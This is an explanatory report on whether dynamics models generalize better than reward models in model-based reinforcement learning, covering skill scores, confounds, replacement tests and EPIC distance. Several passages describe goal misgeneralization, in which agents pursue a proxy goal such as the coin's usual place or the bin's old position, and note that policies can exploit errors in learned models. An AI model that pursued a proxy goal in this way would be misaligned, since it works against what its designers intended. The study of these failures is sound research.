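# Comparing how well dynamics models and reward models generalize when their training data are unequal

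## The parts of a model-based agent and how each is trained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns from the rewards that follow its actions. A model-based agent also learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to decide what to do. It has one learned function that predicts what will happen next and another that predicts how much reward a situation brings. Many model-based agents also have a third that predicts how much reward will follow in the long run.

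A learned function generalizes well if its predictions stay accurate in situations unlike its training data. Sometimes an agent's predictions about what will happen stay accurate in such situations while its predictions about reward fail. The two functions learn from very different amounts and kinds of data, which could be enough to produce this result, so the result doesn't by itself show that knowledge of the world generalizes further than learned objectives do.

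### A robot, a block and a bin

Suppose a robot arm has to put a block in a bin. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Here it is nine numbers giving the position of the gripper, how far open it is, the position of the block, and where on the table the bin stands. An *action* is one command to the arm, such as "move two centimetres to the right". The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. After every action, the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. The reward is 1 on the step when the block lands in the bin, which ends the attempt, and 0 on every other step.

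One step of experience is a *transition*, written (s, a, r, s′): a state, an action, the reward received and the next state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast rewards lose weight with delay. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99 in which an agent that reaches a reward of 1 in 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps has 0.84, so this discount slightly favours speed. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count, and since the robot earns nothing until the last step, it would have no reason to pick up the block.

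### What one transition teaches each function

Training adjusts a function to reduce its *loss*, which measures how far the function's output is from a target. In the simplest version, all three losses are squared errors.

| Function | What it predicts | Loss on one transition |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model f | the next state | ‖f(s, a) − s′‖² |
| Reward model g | the immediate reward | (g(s, a) − r)² |
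| Value function V | the expected return under the current policy | (r + γV(s′) − V(s))² |

Suppose the gripper is holding the block in mid-air, some way from the bin, and the robot moves the gripper two centimetres to the right. The dynamics model's target for this transition is nine numbers, which record, among other things, that the gripper moved the commanded distance, the held block moved with it, and the bin stayed put. The reward model's target is the single number 0, as it is for nearly every other transition. A function that always outputs zero would therefore be wrong on exactly one transition of a successful 100-step attempt and on none of an unsuccessful one.

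The value function also needs a target, but the transition does not contain one. The true target would be the return, which the robot learns only when the attempt is over. The usual substitute is r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted value that the function currently assigns to the next state. If the reward is 0, V(s′) is 0.80 and γ is 0.99, the target for V(s) is 0 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792. If the current estimate of V(s) is 0.70, training raises it slightly. This is temporal-difference learning, and a target of this kind is called *bootstrapped*. Early in training, V(s′) is little more than a guess, so the target is too. The target also changes with the policy, because a state's value depends on how the robot acts from then on. When the robot gets better at grasping, the correct value of every earlier state rises, although nothing about the table or the block has changed.

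Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018), in *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*, built an agent around this division. Their dynamics module learns from squared errors in the next state and some auxiliary losses, without rewards or task labels. They can train it on the experience of a robot that moves at random, then freeze its encoder and train the other module on top. They call that other module the "reward module", but it consists of a policy and a value function, trained with the bootstrapped loss in the last row of the table. Anyone comparing results across papers should check what "reward" means in a component's name, because it can mean immediate reward in one paper and long-run value in another, and the two have different targets.

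Agents use the dynamics and reward models in different ways. PlaNet, the example that Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, makes a new plan at every step. It generates many possible action sequences, predicts with the dynamics model where each would lead, adds up the rewards that the reward model predicts along the way, and refines the sequences accordingly. Other agents train a policy on predicted experience and then follow it. Both approaches have a weakness that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out. The dynamics model is trained to minimize prediction error, but the agent's purpose is to maximize cumulative reward, and a policy can exploit any errors the model still has.

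### DreamerV3 and its successor

DreamerV3 makes a good reference architecture because it has all of these parts and its designers published every loss. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced it in 2023 in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, and *Nature* published it in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. With one fixed configuration it learned more than 150 tasks, from simulated robots to the video game Minecraft. It usually works from images, so it first has to build its own notion of a state. Its *world model*, the learned simulator inside the agent, has six parts:

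- The encoder turns the current image x into a compact code z.
- The sequence model keeps a running memory h, which it updates from the previous memory, code and action.
- The dynamics predictor guesses the code z from h alone, before the image is available.
- The reward predictor estimates the reward r from h and z together.
- The continue predictor estimates, also from h and z, whether the attempt goes on.
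- The decoder reconstructs the image from h and z.

Training fits all six parts together by minimizing a weighted sum of three losses. The prediction loss, with weight 1, is −ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z), where c marks whether the attempt continues. It is small when the model gives high probability to the image, reward and continuation that occurred. The dynamics loss, with weight 1, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far apart the encoder's and the dynamics predictor's probability distributions for z are. This loss has no further effect once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). The representation loss uses the same divergence with weight 0.1, but it adjusts the encoder so that the codes become easier to predict.

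Two features of this design complicate any comparison between its parts. First, the dynamics predictor's target is a code produced by the agent's own encoder, whereas the target in the robot example was nine measured numbers. Second, the reward predictor takes the same codes as input, so if the encoder encodes an unfamiliar image poorly, the predicted reward can be wrong even though the reward predictor has learned the right rule.

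DreamerV3's value function goes by the name of *critic*, and its policy by the name of *actor*. Both learn mainly in imagination: starting from a remembered situation, the world model and the actor generate a short trajectory, with a prediction horizon of 16, and the critic learns to predict the return along it, with γ = 0.997. Its target is a longer-range version of the bootstrapped one,

R = r + γc[(1 − λ)v + λR′],

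where v is the critic's own estimate, R′ is the same quantity computed one step later, and λ sets the balance between them. At the horizon, R is just v. The rewards r in these imagined trajectories are outputs of the reward predictor, so the critic inherits the errors of the reward predictor and the dynamics predictor as well as its own. Hafner and colleagues took precautions. They also train the critic on real stored experience, with a lower weight of 0.3, to help where rewards are hard to predict. They pull it towards a slowly moving average of its own past versions, and they start the outputs of the reward predictor and critic at zero, because large random predictions at the beginning had delayed learning.

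Dreamer 4, presented as the successor in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), carries out these steps in three separate phases. It replaces the recurrent memory with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. In the first phase, the agent learns to compress and predict video, mostly without needing action labels. It learns to predict reward only in the second phase, along with a policy that imitates the recorded players. It learns the value function only in the third, when it practises inside its own world model with the transformer frozen. The agent never interacts with the real game during training.

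The training data also differ between the parts. The Minecraft tasks have sparse rewards of 0 or 1, so to strengthen the signal, the designers filled half of each training mixture with sequences in which the player accomplishes one of the tasks. They applied the dynamics loss only to the other half, an even sample of the recordings, because otherwise the world model would have generated over-optimistic futures. A direct comparison of how far Dreamer 4's dynamics and reward predictions generalize would therefore compare functions trained on different data.

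### When the predictions come apart

Suppose the bin was always on the left side of the table during the robot's training, and someone then moves it to the right. The dynamics model may still correctly predict how the gripper and the block move. But the reward model may predict success when the block lands on the left, where the bin used to be, and the value function may rise as the block approaches that spot.

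Something similar happened in a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin usually lay against the wall at the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a test in which the agent could pass through that wall. The critic gave its highest value around timestep 35, when the agent stood just left of the wall, at the coin's usual place. The agent's behaviour followed a different proxy for the intended goal than the critic did, so one cannot infer what an agent's value function has learned from its actions. This agent had no dynamics model, though, so its continued skill at running and jumping after the change is weaker evidence about how dynamics models generalize than accurate next-state predictions would be.

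Failures of this sort are called *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reserves the term for cases where a model in a new setting still has the capabilities it would need for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal. If the model lacks those capabilities, the failure is a capability failure. Ngo and colleagues apply this distinction to model-based agents. They say a better dynamics model should reduce capability failures, but could make matters worse if the reward model is systematically biased, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

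Some conclude, from cases in which dynamics predictions survive a shift and reward or value predictions do not, that world knowledge by its nature generalizes further than learned objectives. This report tests that further inference, which the points above do not establish. The *component gap* is the drop in reward (or value) skill from familiar to off-distribution data, minus the drop in dynamics skill. Skill is how much better a model predicts than a trivial predictor does on the same data, and off-distribution data are situations rare or absent in training. The inference holds only if the gap persists when both models have had equally good data. If better reward data would close the gap, the solution is to collect such data, and the gap is little evidence about the nature of learned objectives.

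Dynamics models also sometimes fail to generalize. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model in the style of Dreamer 4 on 200 simulated control tasks and tested it on ten new ones. On a standard measure of image similarity, its predicted videos scored 12.4 decibels worse than simply repeating the last frame. Retraining only the dynamics model on 50 random attempts per task barely helped, leaving it 11.3 decibels behind. Retraining the image encoder and decoder as well put it 2.7 decibels ahead, so much of the error came from perception rather than dynamics. *AnyGoal* (2026) found that, across several environments and families of world models, predictions failed even for familiar states and actions when the expert training data seldom combined them.

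### Three confounds

A *confound* is a second difference between the things being compared that could explain the result. According to the *confounding* entry in IUPAC's toxicology glossary, when two or more causal factors go together in a set of data, it is not logically possible to separate their contributions.

Hansen and Wang had three signals meant to show where their world model would go wrong, but all three also rose when a lot was moving in the scene. A high reading could therefore mean an unreliable prediction or just a lot of motion. They divided each signal by the typical amount of motion, and the corrected signals predicted failures better than the raw ones.

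Dynamics models and reward models differ in at least three ways besides what they predict. One is *supervision density*, the amount of informative training signal a component receives per transition. For each transition, the robot's dynamics model receives nine numbers, while its reward model receives one, which is nearly always zero.

*State coverage* is how much of the relevant state-action space the training data visit, and how often. The two models may learn from the same transitions and still differ in coverage, because different regions are relevant to each. A robot that carries its block all over the table has covered most of the space relevant to the dynamics model. But if it has only dropped the block into a bin on the left, the reward model's training data include successes from only one small region.

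*Target noise* is random or systematic error in the training targets. A simulator can provide the exact next state as the dynamics model's target, but a reward label based on camera images may wrongly count a block on the rim as in the bin. The value function's target includes the function's own current errors even when every reward is correct.

Whether these differences should be removed depends on the research question. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* distinguishes a confounder, which lies outside the causal path under study, from a mediator, which lies on it and explains how the cause has its effect. Sparse rewards are a confounder to remove when studying whether objectives are inherently harder to generalize than dynamics, but they may be a large part of why the reward models of working agents fail.

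## Choosing the question and a common scale for error

Before the experiment, the researcher has to decide whether to remove the effects of unequal training data and which unit of error to use. If error is measured in raw units, rescaling the rewards can by itself change which model appears to generalize better.

### The total effect and the controlled effect

Suppose a laboratory trains the robot in the ordinary way, moves the bin to the right and measures a component gap of 0.5. This is the *total effect*, which includes whatever the three confounds contribute. The laboratory then trains the robot again, but gives the reward model labels as informative, as widely spread and as accurate as the dynamics model's, and the gap shrinks to 0.1, which is the *controlled effect*. Someone deciding whether to deploy the first robot should look at the total effect, but only the controlled effect can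 support the claim that objectives are by nature harder to generalize than dynamics.

One argument for caring mainly about the total effect is that the inequality is permanent, so equalizing the supervision would mean studying an agent that nobody will build. An agent receives the correct next state at every step without anyone having to label it, and this continues after deployment. A reward for something people care about exists only where somebody has written a rule, attached a sensor or given a judgement. Errors in the dynamics model are also easier to detect. If the robot's dynamics model has the friction wrong, the block slips and the next observation contradicts the prediction. If its reward model still treats the left side of the table as the place for the block, the error goes undetected until someone provides a reward label there.

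The reply is that collecting more data can close a gap caused by data, and that the effort may be acceptable. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict how close an agent is to its goal in five text-based environments. Models trained in one environment made errors 138% larger, on average, in the others. A single model trained on all five did about as well in each as the model trained only there. But this model had seen data from every environment, so the result supports collecting reward data from the new situation and provides little evidence about collecting more from the old one.

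The disagreement therefore depends on whether anyone can get reward labels from the relevant situations in advance. Such labels are easy to get for a moved bin. In a situation nobody foresaw, the dynamics model has no data either, so its larger supply of data from elsewhere helps only if what it learned there generalizes. Whether that generalizes better than what the reward model learned is again the controlled question.

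Ngo and colleagues warn that a better dynamics model can make a biased reward model more harmful. This is a reason to keep the two models' errors separate, whichever effect one measures. A single figure for how well an agent generalizes would not show which model to repair. Their argument assumes only that a reward model can be biased, and it doesn't imply that reward models generalize worse than dynamics models.

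Some people expect the reverse. They think the ability to judge outcomes generalizes further than the ability to bring them about, and hence that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. They point out that the reward model used to train a language model from human feedback works without much effort, though it is often only a small network, or even a single linear layer, on top of the main model. Human writing is full of information about what people value, so a model that learns to predict text picks up much of it. Checking a proof is also easier than finding one, and people more often fail to reach a good outcome than mistake a bad one for good. An agent that is unsure of a reward can assume the worst, but there is no such simple rule for acting well in an uncertain world.

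This argument compares judging with acting, while the component gap compares judging with predicting. The robot could predict and judge well but still plan badly, so the argument could be right even if reward models generalize worse than dynamics models. The small reward layer is also hard to use as evidence about equal supervision, because the network beneath it has already been trained on a huge amount of text. The layer may show that a reward model needs few labels once it has good features, which an experiment on the controlled effect could test. People who make this argument also accept that a policy optimizing hard against a reward model may find inputs on which the reward model fails.

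### Why raw errors are not comparable

Each part of the agent has its error measured in its own units, and most of these units are arbitrary. If the designers pay the robot 10 for a success instead of 1, the squared errors of an equally good reward model become 100 times larger. Value errors grow with the planning horizon. With γ = 0.997, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to a return of about 333, so a 1% error in the value has a squared error of about 11, against 0.0001 for a 1% error in the reward. Pixel error depends on how much of the image matters. If the block takes up 1% of the picture, a model can fail to predict the block and still get the other 99% right.

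Another problem with latent error, the error in predicting the encoder's codes, is that training can change the scale of the codes. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in LeWorldModel, a world model that learns by predicting its own codes. Normally a penalty term keeps the codes spread out. Without it, the codes collapsed towards one another and became trivial to predict, and the squared error fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about two millionths. Planning success on the four tasks fell from 92% to 2%, 88% to 40%, 56% to 18% and 74% to 48%. Most of these figures come from 50 attempts with one random seed, so their exact sizes are uncertain, but the collapsed model was clearly worse at planning despite its lower error.

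The same weights can give different latent errors depending on how the error is measured. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, trained a new copy of LeWorldModel and got a loss of either 0.015 or 4.6 for the same weights on the same held-out clips. The losses differed because a normalization layer used statistics from the current batch in one case and stored statistics that no longer matched the network in the other. Singh had at first interpreted the larger losses as a failure to converge.

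### The skill score and the component gap

The skill score removes the units by dividing one error by another:

skill = 1 − (model's error ÷ trivial predictor's error)

A perfect model has skill 1, a model no better than the trivial predictor has skill 0, and a worse one has negative skill. Suppose a reward of 1 occurs once in 1,000 steps and all other rewards are 0. Always predicting 0 gives a mean squared error of 0.001, so a reward model with an error of 0.0006 has a skill of 1 − 0.0006/0.001 = 0.4. If a dynamics model has an error of 0.02 and its trivial predictor has an error of 0.5, its skill is 1 − 0.02/0.5 = 0.96. The dynamics model's raw error is about 33 times the reward model's, but it improves much more on its trivial predictor.

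From the skill scores one calculates the component gap:

component gap = (reward skill on familiar data − reward skill on off-distribution data) − (dynamics skill on familiar data − dynamics skill on off-distribution data)

Suppose the bin moves and the errors change as follows.

| Model and data | Model's error | Trivial error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, familiar | 0.0006 | 0.001 | 0.40 |
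| Reward, off-distribution | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Dynamics, familiar | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Dynamics, off-distribution | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.88 |

The gap is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22, so the reward model generalized worse. Comparing raw errors would have suggested the opposite, since the dynamics error rose by 0.04 and the reward error by only 0.0003.

The gap is harder to interpret when the two models start from different levels of skill. This reward model could lose only 0.40 of skill before it was no better than the trivial predictor, while the dynamics model could lose 0.96. The proportion of skill lost is therefore worth reporting too. Here it is 75% for the reward model and about 8% for the dynamics model. Better still, the experimenter can train both models to similar skill on familiar data before moving the bin.

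The choice of trivial predictor matters at least as much. The 0.5 in the example might be the error from always predicting the average state. A predictor that assumes nothing moves could have a much lower error, because the robot's state changes little in one step. If its error were 0.025, the same dynamics model would have a skill of 0.2 instead of 0.96. Experimenters should choose the trivial predictors before seeing the results and, where two are reasonable, report the gap under both. A technical slip can also change the skill greatly, as Singh's figures show. LeWorldModel's released weights had 0.41 times the error of a predictor that assumes no motion, a skill of 0.59. Without the pixel normalization used in training, the same weights had 5.1 times that predictor's error, a skill of −4.1.

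The experimenter also has to recompute the trivial error for each dataset. If rewards come once in 100 steps in the new situation, always predicting 0 has an error of 0.01. A reward model with an error of 0.004 then has a skill of 0.6, higher than on familiar data, even though its raw error has risen almost sevenfold. If the test data contain no rewards, the trivial error is zero and the score is undefined. The experimenter should measure a value function's error against the returns the agent went on to receive, because bootstrapped targets depend partly on the function's own predictions.

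### Objective mismatch

Skill is an average over the test data, and a good average doesn't guarantee good decisions. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed that improving a dynamics model's predictions need not improve the return, a problem they named objective mismatch. They trained 1,000 dynamics models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for the half-cheetah, a simulated running animal. For each model they recorded the likelihood, meaning the probability it gave to the next states that occurred, and the return an agent earned by planning with it. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher return on data from expert behaviour, but they found no clear trend on data spread over the whole state space.

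They then tried to break the connection between likelihood and return. They took a pole-balancing model that gave a return of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered the return without lowering the likelihood. The return fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. The plans made with the two models looked alike except around one time step, where a small change in the prediction produced a different action. This search proves that such models exist, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them.

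Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, controlled where the errors fell. In their small grid world, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The state has twelve numbers, six of which are irrelevant to the task, such as the position of a wandering distractor. Two models had nearly identical total errors, 0.151 and 0.152. The first had noise only in the irrelevant numbers, and the agent succeeded 97% of the time. The second had noise in the relevant ones, and the agent succeeded 37% of the time. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error in the relevant numbers.

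A model can have a low error on the relevant numbers and still lead the agent to fail. Wang and colleagues also trained a dynamics model on 12,000 random transitions, in which the agent seldom picked up the key. The model's average errors were small, but at the moment of pickup it gave the "carrying the key" variable a value of 0.19 when the correct value was 1. As a result, the door never opened in the planner's predictions, and the agent succeeded 0% of the time. Another learned model had the lowest relevant error of all, but the agent succeeded only 4% of the time because the model's predictions drifted when they were based on its own earlier output. The missed pickup shows that rare decisive events can hurt a dynamics model much as rare rewards hurt a reward model. An average over all transitions would hide this, so a comparison should also report each model's error at the events the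 task depends on.

The mismatch also appears in models that predict latent codes. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026), Singh compared three versions of LeWorldModel with errors of 0.83, 0.41 and 0.12 relative to assuming no motion. For goals 25 frames away, success rates rose with accuracy, from 78% to 84% to 94%. For goals 100 frames away, the rates were 54%, 12% and 20% in the same order, and the two more accurate versions tended to overshoot. The evidence is thin, since Singh used one seed and the least accurate version also had a shorter memory, which might explain its success. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) treats reliance on the quality scores commonly used for predicted video as a new instance of objective mismatch.

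A higher return doesn't prove better prediction either. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) describes agents that did better at their tasks after extra training in predicting their environment. When the researchers trained them on mismatched observations instead of the correct ones, the agents predicted much less accurately but kept a substantial part of the improvement. Some of it must have come from something other than better predictions.

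### Replacing one component with the truth

One can measure how much a component's errors reduce an agent's return by replacing the component with the true one and recording the change. This is often straightforward in a simulator, because the simulator itself is the true dynamics model and the rule that issues the rewards is the true reward model. An agent that plans at every step, like PlaNet, can use the replacement immediately. An agent that learns its policy from imagined trajectories, like DreamerV3, has to learn the policy again with the new component. The true value function is harder to obtain because it depends on the policy, but the experimenter can estimate it by running that policy many times from each state and averaging the returns.

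Replacing each model separately isn't enough, because their errors interact. After the bin moves, the robot might produce these results:

| Dynamics model | Reward model | Successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | 6 |
| True | Learned | 1 |
| Learned | True | 70 |
| True | True | 95 |

With the learned reward model, perfect dynamics reduce the number of successes. The robot now carries the block reliably to the place where the bin used to be, and no longer drops it in the right bin by luck. This is the harm that Ngo and colleagues warn of. With the true reward model, perfect dynamics add 25 successes. Correcting the reward adds 64 successes with learned dynamics and 94 with true dynamics. The experimenter needs all four rows because the effect of each model's errors depends on which version of the other model it is paired with.

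Conversely, flawed dynamics can undermine a perfect reward function. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) gives the example of a video game in which a spaceship earns 20 points for hitting the middle of a target. The dynamics model predicts each pixel from a surrounding patch that is too small to include an approaching bullet, so it generates a garbled picture that could never appear in the real game. The true reward for such a picture is undefined, so a reward function could assign it any value and still be perfect on every real state. The agent's plan nevertheless depends on that value.

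Talvitie instead starts the model and the real environment from the same state, gives both the same actions, and compares the rewards at each step. If s is the real state after t steps and z is the model's state, the error at that step is |R(s, a) − R̂(z, a)|, where R is the true reward and R̂ the learned one. Talvitie proved that, for deterministic environments and action sequences chosen without looking at the states, the discounted sum of these errors bounds the error in the agent's value estimates. This bound is at least as tight as the one from adding up separate reward and dynamics errors. The model may reach a wrong state and still predict the right reward, and then the dynamics error doesn't make the value estimate worse.

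Experiments that replace a learned component with an exact one have sometimes found that the component's errors had little effect on the return. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) tested agents that use short predicted trajectories to help train their policy or value function. Replacing the learned dynamics model with the simulator often made very little difference. A large drop or improvement in dynamics skill might therefore have had little effect on those agents' return.

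Min and colleagues used the same idea to find which part of a system was at fault. A planner proposed 300 action sequences from the same starting state, and the world model scored each by how close its predicted result came to the goal. The researchers measured the rank correlation between these scores and the real distances from the goal, then replaced the predicted results with encodings of what really happened and measured it again. On two LeWorldModel tasks, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.98 (Reacher) and from 0.19 to 0.63 (PushT), so much of the error on those tasks came from prediction. On a third task, Cube, the correlation stayed near zero even with the real results. The fault there was in the encoding or the distance-to-goal score, which does the job of a reward model in this system, so improving the dynamics model alone could not have fixed it.

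They also found that the larger part of an error isn't always the more harmful one. They split prediction error into a part common to all 300 sequences and a part that differed between them. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In 6 of those 14, correcting only the part that differed led to better choices than correcting only the common part, although it left more total error. When they carried out the chosen actions in a separate test, correcting the common part worked better on two tasks, so the result depends on the setting.

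### EPIC distance for reward functions

Squared error can be misleading for reward functions, because two that look very different can lead to the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best. *Potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is any bounded function of the state, doesn't change it either. With a suitable Φ, the robot would get a little extra reward whenever the block moved closer to the bin. Over time, these extra amounts cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. The squared error between the original and shaped rewards would still be nonzero at almost every step.

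Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the *EPIC distance* to ignore such differences. EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its first step converts each reward function R into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random from chosen distributions. The added terms cancel any shaping. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardized functions over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

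EPIC = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

It is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

The usual alternative is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does, but this can miss serious errors. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and appears to have learned correctly. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state. The EPIC distance would show the difference between the two rewards beforehand, provided the chosen transitions included these states.

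In a maze task, the distance predicted how useful four learned reward functions would be. Two functions with distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward produced policies with returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 from the true reward itself. Two others, at 0.57 and 0.78, produced returns of −27 and −31. The first pair also did much better than the second after the researchers moved the maze's wall. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance guarantees a small loss of return, but the guarantee weakens if the best policies often visit transitions that the chosen set rarely includes.

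They built a reward function called Mirage to exploit this limitation. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote state, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random exploration, almost zero on expert transitions, and 0.40 on a mixture of the two. Agents trained on Mirage did as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. The error in the reward model that still rewards the bin's old position could go unnoticed in the same way if few blocks in the test data landed there.

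*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a different objection. The random pairs of states in the standard form include transitions that never happen, so the method evaluates a learned reward model on inputs far outside its training data, where its outputs may be inaccurate. In a generalization study, such errors would distort the score on familiar data and could make the drop to unfamiliar data look smaller than it is. The problem doesn't arise if the reward depends only on the state reached. As *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, the standard form then differs from the original reward only by a constant, and the distance depends on the plain correlation, although the choice of states still matters.

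Shen and colleagues used this simpler version in their study of text-based environments. They also reported a naive "monotonic" baseline's score, so we can calculate a skill score. On household tasks, the model trained on them had a distance of 0.212 and the baseline had 0.532, which gives a skill of 0.60. In the other four environments, the model's average distance was 0.543 and the baseline's was 0.542, a skill of zero. A model trained on web shopping did worse, with a distance of about 0.71 in three of the other environments, as if its predictions had no relation to the true reward.

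Yet their method, StateFactory, had an average distance of 0.297 without any training on these rewards, close to the 0.282 of the model trained on all five environments. It uses a large language model to list the objects in a scene and their properties, and calculates the reward from their similarity to the goal. Adding it to an existing agent raised the success rate on household tasks from 34% to 56%. So predicting reward in a new environment can work when the state description is good, though the language model had a great deal of prior training. The study didn't measure how well dynamics predictions transferred between the same environments, so it provides only the reward half of a component gap.

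### When the measures disagree

Skill, return and EPIC distance can give different answers about the same agent, and the disagreement often points to the cause.

| Result | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics skill is low, but true dynamics barely raise the return | The errors concern things the planner ignores, or another component limits the agent | Skill on the task-relevant parts of the state |
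| Dynamics skill is high, but true dynamics raise the return a lot | The model misses a rare, decisive event | Error at that event |
| Reward skill is low, but the EPIC distance is near zero | The rewards have the wrong scale or extra shaping | Whether the agent combines them with other rewards |
| The EPIC distance is near zero, but the agent pursues the wrong goal | The test transitions omit the states that attract the agent | EPIC on states the agent plans to visit |

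The scale problem in the third row is easy to produce. A reward model that predicts 0.1 for every success and 0 otherwise has an EPIC distance of zero from the true reward, but a skill of only 0.19. The robot's best policy is unchanged if this is its only reward, but if there is also a fixed penalty for using energy, that penalty may outweigh the predicted reward for success.

For the controlled question, skill is the better primary measure because it describes what each model has learned and doesn't depend on a particular planner. EPIC distance is a useful check on the reward model, but it has no counterpart for dynamics models, and subtracting a drop in dynamics skill from a rise in EPIC distance would mix two scales. For the total question, the four-way replacement test is more relevant because it measures how each model's errors affect the agent's behaviour. However, its result is specific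 to one agent with one planner. A reward model that is wrong about a region the planner never evaluates will pass this test, but may fail with a better planner that does evaluate that region.

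## Counting the supervision each part receives

Before training, the researcher can estimate how much supervision the dataset contains for the dynamics model and for the reward model. For each model, this involves counting the labeled transitions and the labels that differ from the default value, and estimating the information in each label in bits. The default is what a trivial predictor would guess, such as 0 for a rare reward or "nothing has moved" for a next state.

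### Missing labels and zero labels

People call rewards "sparse" in two senses. In the robot's data, every transition has a reward label, and nearly all the labels are 0. Each zero is still informative, because it records that the block didn't land in the bin on that step. In other datasets, most transitions have no reward label, because a person or a sensor would have had to provide one. *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attached rewards to only 0.2% of the stored transitions in one set of simulated control tasks. At that rate, a dataset of a million transitions would have 2,000 reward labels. If the reward came once in 1,000 steps, about two of those labels would mark successes.

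*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example in which missing reward labels cause a problem that rewards of zero don't. An agent stands in a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one at the far end. It can see what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. An agent that assumes the best about rewards it hasn't seen never presses the button and keeps taking the small coin because it is closer. Adding visible, informative rewards on all the other tiles doesn't help. A dataset with reward labels on 99% of its transitions may therefore still lack the labels that matter.

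The dataset should mark a missing label with its own symbol, because writing 0 instead creates false labels. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot received a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and -1 for watering a wet one, but it saw these rewards only on steps where it used monitoring, which reduced its reward by 0.2. When they replaced the unseen rewards with 0, watering without monitoring seemed to earn no reward, and the robot learned to monitor all the time. When they discarded the unlabelled steps, it monitored whenever it watered. When they trained a reward model on the observed labels and used its predictions for the other steps, the robot soon stopped monitoring and earned the most reward.

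Filling in missing rewards with 0 can still be reasonable if the only aim is a good policy. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that it often worked better than more sophisticated methods of inferring the rewards. The false zeros bias the rewards, but the extra transitions reduce sampling error. In their analysis, sampling error grows with the square of the planning horizon and the bias grows only in proportion to it, so the method suits long tasks with a lot of unlabelled data. It also does little harm when the unlabelled behaviour was mediocre, because its true rewards would have been low anyway.

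However, filling in missing reward labels with 0 would distort a comparison of dynamics and reward models. Suppose a random tenth of the transitions have labels and the researcher writes 0 for the rest. A reward model trained on squared error then learns to predict 0.1 for every success, so its skill is only 0.19, even if the policy is no worse.

### The information in a rare reward

The entropy of a label is the average number of bits it takes to record, given how often each value occurs. For a label that is 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise, the formula, as in *Trading information complexity for error* (2016), is

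h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose the robot's dataset has 1,000,000 transitions, all with reward labels, and a success once in 1,000 steps. Then

h(0.001) = 0.001 × 9.966 + 0.999 × 0.00144 ≈ 0.0114 bits per label,

or about 11,400 bits in all. The 1,000 successes account for nearly 10,000 of these bits, and the 999,000 zeros share the remaining 1,400.

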